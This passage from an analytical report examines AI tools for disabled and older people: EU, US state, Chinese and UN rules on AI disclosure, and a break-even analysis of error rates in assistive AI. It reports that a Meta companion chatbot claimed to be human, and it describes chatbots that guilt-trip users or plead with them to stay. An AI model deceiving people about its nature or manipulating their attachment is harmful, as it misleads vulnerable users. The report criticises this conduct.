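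The first, in Article 50(2), requires the provider, here the company that supplies the voice, to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The European Commission's guidelines exempt assistive technology that "only transforms authentic human input", and give AAC and custom synthetic voices as examples because they don't change the meaning of what the person is communicating. But the guidelines also list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the things that need a mark. The same voice clone could therefore be exempt when Maria uses it to talk but need a mark when an advertising agency uses it to sell shoes.

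The word "only" will be hard to apply. If Maria types every word, the device clearly just turns her input into speech. If she types initials and picks the sentence she had in mind, the exemption probably still applies. But if she types three keywords and a model writes a joke, the model has supplied some of the meaning. The company can't easily tell how she produced each sentence.

It could mark all of them, and Maria wouldn't hear the difference. But a mark that others can detect may have side effects. For example, if her bank's phone line rejected synthetic voices to stop fraud, it could lock her out of her account. The bank would need another way for her to prove who she is.

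The second duty, labelling deepfakes, could apply to Maria herself or to her employer. The guidelines' section on deepfakes contains no exemption for AAC. When she talks to friends or posts a family video, she does not have to label anything, because the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use. That exclusion does not cover her use at work, but if she is an employee, the duty would normally fall on her employer.

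Even then, her voice counts as a deepfake only if it would falsely appear authentic. In a meeting, her colleagues can see the device and know that the words are hers, so the voice seems unlikely to mislead them. A podcast is less clear because listeners might think they are hearing her natural speech, and one of the guidelines' examples of a deepfake is a news podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices. The Commission defines authenticity partly by how the content was made, so a cautious producer would label Maria's episode.

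For audio, the code of practice calls for a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning. "This audio is AI-generated" would describe the sound accurately, but listeners might conclude that an AI had also written Maria's words. AAC users such as Weinberg already face that suspicion. The code encourages deployers to explain what the AI changed, so Maria could say, "You're hearing an AI copy of my voice. The words are mine." That would inform listeners without taking credit from her, but it would be better if the Commission extended the AAC exemption to deepfake labels, at least where the user is speaking for herself and has chosen the words.

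### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Labelling a system doesn't make it lawful. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system does three things:

1. It exploits one of those vulnerabilities.
2. It materially distorts the person's behaviour, whether that is its aim or just its effect.
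3. It causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

In separate guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits users' mental disabilities to get them to buy expensive medical products. A regulator wouldn't have to show that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. This avoids much of the philosophical argument about whether deception requires intent. But the significant-harm condition is hard to meet. A companion chatbot that persuades a lonely man to hand over his savings would probably meet it, but one that makes him feel guilty about logging off might not.

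The Digital Omnibus expanded the list of banned practices by adding two paragraphs to Article 5, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Companion chatbot laws in US states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. The laws differ a good deal in when they require a notice. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the rules in California, Oregon and Washington, and New York's law was the first of the four in the table to take effect:

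| State | In force from | When an adult must get a notice | Regular reminders for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | At the start, but no more than once a day | Every three hours |
| California | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | None |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | At the start | Every three hours |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | If a reasonable person would believe the chatbot is human | None specified |

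Children get more protection. California requires a reminder every three hours if the company knows that the user is a minor, and Washington will require one every hour. Neither state gives similar protection to adults with cognitive disabilities. That may be deliberate, because companies would have to find out who has such a disability, and many people wouldn't want to tell them.

Washington's law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. This would directly address the behavior of Meta's "Big sis Billie", which claimed to be human. Gluck notes that the requirement may force companies to change how a chatbot works, whereas the other two states mostly require a notice.

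Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Most tools that read labels, caption speech or fill in forms fall outside these laws because they aren't companions. Under *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a companion must simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and holding a continuing conversation about personal matters. Oregon's definition is similar. California and Washington define companions more broadly, as chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship, so their laws may also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

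Two of the exemptions matter for disabled and older people. Oregon excludes software used solely to support the care of patients or residents in a facility. A talking companion in a care home might therefore not have to tell users that it is AI, though they would include many of the people most likely to mistake it for a person. Oregon also exempts stand-alone smart speakers. California and Washington do so only if the speaker doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

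The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets an injured person sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither California's law nor New York's mentions accessibility. Both require a "clear and conspicuous" notice, and New York lets the company give it "either verbally or in writing". A company could therefore argue that a written notice is enough for a blind user or a spoken one for a deaf user. A court might well rule that a notice isn't clear to someone who can't perceive it, but lawmakers could have avoided the question by requiring notice in a form the user can perceive.

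### Federal law and the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires state and local governments, and businesses open to the public, to communicate effectively with disabled people. It doesn't require anyone to disclose that they use AI. But if a hospital tells sighted patients that its chatbot is an AI, the hospital should make sure that blind patients can get the same information.

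The ADA also requires access to the service itself, which is often a bigger problem than access to the AI notice. A chat window that traps keyboard users or has unlabelled buttons could violate the ADA even if its AI notice is good. Courts disagree about whether the ADA covers businesses that exist only online, so someone who can't use a companion app has a weaker case than someone who can't use a hospital's chatbot.

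U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would have required chatbots to disclose that they aren't human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, and barred them from claiming to be human. It would also have banned AI companions for minors. The interval in most state laws is three hours, so the bill's repeated disclosures would appear in many more conversations.

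### A "reasonable person" and a man with dementia

Suppose a man in California has moderate dementia and chats most evenings with an AI companion that has a woman's name and photograph. When he signed up, the app told him that the companion was an AI, and he understood, but he has since forgotten.

California's law requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled. If that means someone with an ordinary memory, the company can argue that such a person would remember the sign-up screen, so it owes the man no further notice. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law doesn't explain how to apply the test. The firm suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway, because users can sue.

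A court could instead ask what a reasonable member of the product's audience would believe. Since 1983, when an advertising claim is aimed at a particular group, such as older people, the Federal Trade Commission has judged whether it is deceptive by considering how a reasonable member of that group would take it. This test would help the man if the company marketed its companion to people in care homes, but much less if the company marketed it to everyone, because most of the audience wouldn't have dementia.

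An earlier version of the law would have avoided this problem. In July 2025, California's bill required a disclosure before any interaction began and another every three hours, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading, SB 243* (2025). The final law kept the three-hour reminder only for minors.

The man would do somewhat better in New York, where he would get a notice at the start of his first conversation each day. But if he chats for 20 minutes in the morning, afternoon and evening, the company has to give only the morning notice, since the law doesn't require another that day unless a conversation lasts three hours. By the evening he may have forgotten it. Washington's law has no once-a-day limit, so he should get a notice at the start of each conversation.

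The EU's guidelines would protect him best. Under them, providers should expect a public chatbot to have older and disabled users, and should give them reminders. More importantly, the guidelines require disclosure when he asks whether the companion is real, or writes something that suggests he thinks it is. If he writes, "What time will you be home?", the system should gently tell him that it is a computer program, even if he saw a notice five minutes ago.

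This approach doesn't require the company to know a user's diagnosis, and it doesn't depend on an imaginary average person or a timer. Rules based on a diagnosis or a three-hour reminder would have helped Thongbue Wongbandue little, because he had no diagnosis and chatted only briefly, but he did ask whether Billie was real. Its weakness is that software has to recognise confusion and will sometimes interrupt people who are joking or role-playing, though that is much less harmful than letting a confused man set out to catch a train.

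### China's draft rules

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required providers to tell people clearly that they were dealing with AI, to remind them if they showed signs of dependence, and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

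The draft would also require providers to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property seemed to be in danger. It would bar providers from offering older users a service that imitates their relatives. The final rules may differ.

The ban on imitating relatives would protect someone who might mistake a chatbot for her dead husband, or believe a fake grandson who asks for money. But it would apply to every older person, including a 75-year-old widow who knows what the chatbot is and finds it comforting. Because the ban is based on age, it would restrict an 80-year-old engineer but not a confused man of 50. Alerts to relatives would also reduce older people's privacy.

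### The UN convention and disability organisations

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is useful for judging such rules because it protects both access and choice. Its most relevant articles are:

- Article 9, which requires countries to take steps to make information and communication technologies accessible.
- Article 12, which recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and a right to support in using it.
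- Article 21, which protects the right to express oneself and get information through a form of communication one chooses, including sign language, braille and AAC.

The EU and China are parties to the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but hasn't ratified it, so it doesn't bind U.S. states.

An accessible AI notice fits all three articles, because it gives people information and leaves the decision to them. A rule that stopped adults with intellectual disabilities from using companion chatbots would be hard to reconcile with Article 12. The UN committee that monitors the convention has said that even when a person's wishes are hard to establish, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's "will and preferences", not on their own view of what is best. Article 21 supports an AAC user who wants to speak at work in her own cloned voice without a disclaimer that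 casts doubt on her words.

Disability organisations have asked both for more access to AI and for limits on it. The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations across Europe, wanted the AI Act to impose accessibility requirements on all AI systems. The final Act imposes them directly only on high-risk systems, a category that excludes most chatbots and description tools. The World Federation of the Deaf, in its warning about signing avatars, asked for a limit. Labelling an avatar "AI-generated" does not stop an institution from replacing its interpreters.

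## How can the gains in access be weighed against the harm from misplaced trust?

A tool that makes mistakes can still be worth using if the alternative is worse, so it should be compared with what the person would otherwise have, which might be a skilled human helper, an intrusive one or nobody. At error rates like those in the diary study of blind people, a rough calculation suggests that an AI tool is worth using for everyday questions, but not for medicine doses unless the user can catch nearly all of its mistakes. Human-like design mostly increases whatever good or harm the tool already does, though warmth could do more damage if it makes the answers less accurate.

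### What the person would have without it

Suppose a deaf woman needs to talk to a surgeon. A signing avatar would be a poor substitute for a good interpreter if the hospital has booked one, but it may be the best way to ask her where it hurts if she arrives at three in the morning and nobody there can sign.

Human help can also be poor. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% of whom could fully understand the sign language interpretation on television. Hearing interpreters usually followed Chinese grammar instead of sign language grammar.

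Even accurate help can be unpleasant to receive. For *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people in the United States, including blind, deaf, chronically ill and neurodivergent people. One woman with chronic fatigue appreciated human help but said it made her "feel more disabled". A deafblind man said he often had to train his helpers, who could get nervous or upset about things they didn't understand.

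But disabled people sometimes prefer a human to a machine. In the AFB survey by Silverman and colleagues, 75% of disabled respondents said they would rather deal with a human than a chatbot for technical support that involved private details such as an account number.

Sometimes no human help is available. A deaf woman in the focus groups used AI to transcribe her classes on Zoom because her school didn't provide transcription. She thought she might have had to retake the course without it. For her, a transcript with mistakes was much better than none.

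### Using a tool without trusting it

Seventeen of the 20 participants used generative AI, but none trusted it unconditionally. One called it "a means to an end" in a mostly inaccessible world. Another distrusted AI tools but used them because they had trouble finding work and couldn't keep up the communication style employers expected. A third ran emails through ChatGPT after a professor yelled at them for writing unprofessionally.

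This is reliance without trust, though Johnson and colleagues call it "trust by necessity". People decide whether to use a tool by comparing it with their other options, so they can sensibly use one they expect to be wrong quite often if the only alternative is to go without.

One participant said that she trusted these tools "because I use it literally every day". The researchers interpret this as necessity rather than confidence. They may be right, since she also asked her doctor the same questions to see if the answers matched. But frequent use may also have made her more trusting.

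Scepticism doesn't protect people much if they can't check the answer. A blind man who doubts a label reader will still take the wrong dose if the app misreads the label and nobody else is there to read it. Checking also takes energy, and one participant pointed out that people with little energy may just need a quick answer.

A sample of twenty people is too small to show how common any of this is. Only three of them avoided generative AI, for reasons that included privacy, energy use and tools that don't understand sign language. They may have been able to avoid it partly because they had other ways to get what they needed.

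### A break-even calculation

Suppose a tool answers 67 out of 100 questions usefully and 22 wrongly, and doesn't answer the other 11. These figures are illustrative, but the error rate is about the same as in the diary study.

Count a useful answer as worth 1 point. A wrong answer costs nothing if the user catches it and *L* points if they don't. If they catch a share *d* of the errors (a different *d* from the effect sizes in earlier sections), the net value of the tool is:

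67 − 22(1 − *d*)*L*

Having no tool and no helper scores zero, so the tool is worth using if the result is positive. If the user never checks anything, *d* is 0 and the tool is worth using only if *L* is below about 3. That might be true of questions about the colour of a shirt. A wrong cooking time that ruins dinner might cost 10 points, and a wrong dose of medicine 100 or more. The table shows the share of errors the user has to catch to break even:

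| Cost of a missed error (*L*) | With 22 errors | If the tool declines to answer half of those 22 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None |
| 10 | 70% | 39% |
| 100 | 97% | 94% |

Declining to answer helps a lot when mistakes cause moderate harm, but when they cause great harm, the user still has to catch almost all of the remaining errors.

If a better model gave 84 useful answers and 5 wrong ones, the tool would be worth using at *L* = 10 even for someone who never checked its answers. At *L* = 100, the user would still have to catch 83% of the errors, and people may check less as errors become rarer.

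### How many errors do people catch?

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured something close to *d*. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people 15 products, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and an app that named whatever they photographed. The participants then judged whether each name was right.

The 12 participants caught 49% of the errors on average, with large differences between people. They did no better when they repeated the task. When they accepted a wrong name, they felt certain or very certain 84% of the time. Many of them probably didn't realise how much they had missed, since eight said that spotting the errors wasn't difficult.

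With *d* at 0.49, the tool in the example is worth using only if a missed error does less harm than about six useful answers do good. But this value of *d* is uncertain. The researchers chose some products that feel almost identical, which made errors harder to catch than, say, a tube of cream described as tablets. They also asked people to look for errors, which would have made them more alert than usual. In interviews, participants discussed 20 cases of someone regularly using a particular app, and in nine the person never checked its output.

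### How human-like design changes the result

Human-like design can change how much people use a tool. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot. If people still catch the same share of errors, more use increases whatever net benefit or harm the tool already has. Suppose a pleasant voice leads someone to ask 130 questions instead of 100, and they still catch 49% of the errors. The tool's value rises from 33 to 43 points if each missed error subtracts 3 points, but falls from −45 to −59 if each subtracts 10.

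It may also change *d*. If the voice makes people less watchful and they catch only 40% of the errors, the 130 questions are worth 36 points when each missed error subtracts 3 points, still slightly more than the original 33. Conversation could also raise *d*, because people can ask follow-up questions that expose a mistake. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in blind users.

The biggest risk may be to accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer led to about seven more errors per 100 questions on average. If seven of the 67 useful answers become wrong, the tool's value at *L* = 3 falls from 33 to 16, and people would have to ask more than twice as many questions to get the same value. Those tests didn't involve reading labels, so the loss could be smaller in a label reader, but a developer should measure it before adding warmth.

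### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the time, and sometimes the money, that checking takes. A blind designer in the focus groups asked ChatGPT which items on a form were selected, and it told her they were the ones with red check marks. She had to remind it that she was blind and ask again. Another participant had no paid work and couldn't easily afford the version of ChatGPT that doesn't have tight usage limits.

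It also leaves out privacy. One blind man asked a person he trusted, rather than AI, to read his private documents because "I don't know what's on the document" until someone reads it. In the AFB survey, 36% of disabled respondents and 43% of non-disabled respondents valued privacy more than the independence and efficiency that AI offers. No single weight for privacy would suit both these respondents and people with the opposite preference.

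Dignity is even harder to measure. Asking a machine instead of a person can spare someone the feeling of being a burden, and it can also let them help others. For example, a blind man who speaks English and Spanish uses ChatGPT to translate documents for his Spanish-speaking mother. But Johnson and colleagues warn that replacing human help with AI removes chances for people to learn from and care for one another.

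An average can also hide which users are harmed. Suppose one user catches 90% of the tool's errors and another catches 10%, and each missed error subtracts 10 points. The first user gains 45 points overall, while the second loses 131. The second is more likely to be someone who is tired, new to the tool or living alone. The company may earn the same from both, so it has little financial reason to treat them differently unless the law or its reputation gives it one.

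### When AI stands in for an accessible service

The deaf student was better off with AI transcription than with nothing, but her school should have provided transcription. If everyone counts her case as a success for AI, the school has less reason to provide it.

Tang and colleagues note that developers often adapt AI to disabled people by asking them for recordings or images to train it on. They accept that this improves performance but warn, as disability scholars and accessibility specialists often do, that relying on it too much can shift work and responsibility onto disabled users and divert attention from more fundamental changes. They want human help to be available when AI fails.

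A related objection, from *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), is that human-like AI promotes the communication norms of people who aren't autistic. Using ChatGPT to soften blunt emails may be an example.

Some people in the AFB survey used AI to make up for an inaccessible service. Screen readers couldn't read the tax form on which AI made serious errors. A blind job applicant had to take a test based on pictures and used ChatGPT to describe them, but the descriptions kept changing. The applicant didn't get the job and thought this might have been part of the reason. Silverman and colleagues recommend that organisations make documents accessible when they create them, using AI where appropriate, instead of leaving users to do it with their own AI tools.

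It's unclear how often AI leads organisations to do less on accessibility. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) cites annual scans of the home pages of a million popular websites. The share with detectable accessibility failures fell from 95.9% in 2024 to 94.8% in 2025, then rose back to 95.9% in 2026. Gullo reports that many accessibility practitioners blame the rise on developers who publish AI-generated pages without checking them. That is plausible, but such a small change could have other causes. The rise also isn't evidence that developers are neglecting accessibility because they expect users to have AI.

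None of this is a good reason to discourage disabled people from using AI. Eggert, in *Band-aid accessibility*, supports anyone who uses AI coding tools to get round a barrier, while acknowledging the worry that software companies may then do less to remove barriers themselves. These views are compatible because the user and the organisation face different choices. Someone who has to file a tax return tonight can only use AI or go without help. The tax office can also fix the form so that a screen reader can read out the actual text, without the risk of an AI misreading it. The tax office should therefore compare an AI workaround with an accessible form rather than with no help at all.

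### Precaution, function and context

In *All Too Human?* (2024), Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for precaution. They think human-like features can do harm mainly by creating trust and emotional attachment. Someone who feels close to an assistant may tell it secrets, let it make decisions for them, or feel guilty when they can't meet the needs it claims to have. The researchers also describe possible harms to society, such as people abandoning difficult human relationships for easy artificial ones. They accept that these harms are hypothetical but think developers should take them seriously.

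Before adding a human-like feature, a developer should therefore ask whether its benefits justify the likelihood and severity of the harm. Akbulut and colleagues leave open whether harms should count for more than benefits, and whether to rule out any feature that could do especially severe harm. If harm counted double, and 49% of errors were caught, the tool would stop being worth using once a missed error did more harm than about three useful answers do good, instead of about six.

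Human-like features can be hard to withdraw, which is a good reason for caution. When Replika's developers made their companions less warm, some users said they were heartbroken and compared it to losing a loved one. But delay can also do harm, because someone who can't read a screen may need a human-like voice now. The paper lists such a voice as a human-like feature, along with claims to feel lonely. The researchers don't propose removing voices, and they want developers to decide case by case.

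Freire and colleagues' principle is that a cue shouldn't imply more than the job requires. It can be used to decide such cases quickly for a label-reading tool, but it is less useful for a companion chatbot, because the chatbot's job is to be companionable.

Xiao and colleagues would let human-likeness vary with culture and context. The differences between Brazil and Japan in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment give this some support, though those findings are exploratory. People also differ within any country, and a blind person in Japan may need speech as much as one in Brazil. It seems reasonable to adapt a tool's tone and politeness to local expectations, but any dose it gives has to be correct for every user.

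### Three kinds of rule

*The Three Praxes Framework* (2026), a review of accessibility research, concludes that the main question about AI for disabled people is how to configure it and who takes part in its design and oversight. Regulators and companies could answer this with three kinds of rule:

- Uniform limits apply the same restrictions to every product, such as a ban on expressed feelings.
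- User choice lets each person decide how human-like a product should be.
- Rules by stakes require more checking when a mistake would do more harm.

A uniform ban on personas would take little away from users of an app that reads medicine labels aloud, but it wouldn't correct any misread doses. A ban on natural voices would be worse, because some people with hearing loss understand them better. Users could be allowed to choose the voice, but someone who chooses a plain one still can't tell whether the app has misread 15 mg as 5 mg.

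Rules that limit the app's use according to the stakes would help much more. Suppose a user asks 90 everyday questions, where a missed error does 1 point of harm, and 10 high-stakes questions, where it does 100. At the original error rates, if the user catches half of the errors, the everyday questions produce a net benefit of about 50 points and the high-stakes ones a net harm of about 103. Using the app for everything therefore does more harm than good, but using it only for everyday questions keeps the benefit.

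The two groups are hard to tell apart. An app can recognise a medicine label, but it can't detect that a guest has a peanut allergy, so users should be able to tell it when an answer matters. Refusing every serious question would also be a mistake. Johnson and colleagues point out that "ask your doctor" is useless advice to someone who can't get an appointment. They would prefer the tool to give the best information it can, with warnings and ways to reach a pharmacist or another professional.

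A farm advice line needs speech, because some of its callers can't read. Limiting the use of voices in all software would exclude them. Making the software less friendly wouldn't stop it from mistaking one crop for another. Callers should be able to choose the language and perhaps the dialect, but a long menu of personality settings would only delay the answer.

One mistake by a farming advice line can reach many people. If it tells 5,000 farmers to plant two weeks too early, a whole district could lose its crop, and farmers would have no neighbours with a good harvest to turn to. But many callers ask the same questions, so an agronomist can check the planting advice once for all of them. The line could transfer callers to a person for rarer questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as how much pesticide to mix.

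The break-even calculation hardly applies to a companion chatbot, because most of what it produces is neither right nor wrong. A uniform ban on warmth would remove what its users came for. User choice deserves more weight for this product than for the other two, since an adult who knows what the chatbot is may reasonably want it to be affectionate. But that choice is less free if the chatbot pleads with users to stay, and someone who has forgotten that it is a machine isn't choosing an artificial companion.

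Some uniform limits still make sense for companion chatbots. A chatbot shouldn't claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, propose meeting in person, or say it will suffer if the user leaves. A companion can be affectionate without doing any of these things. Rules that vary with the stakes should depend on what the user seems about to do, such as send money, harm themselves or travel to meet the chatbot.
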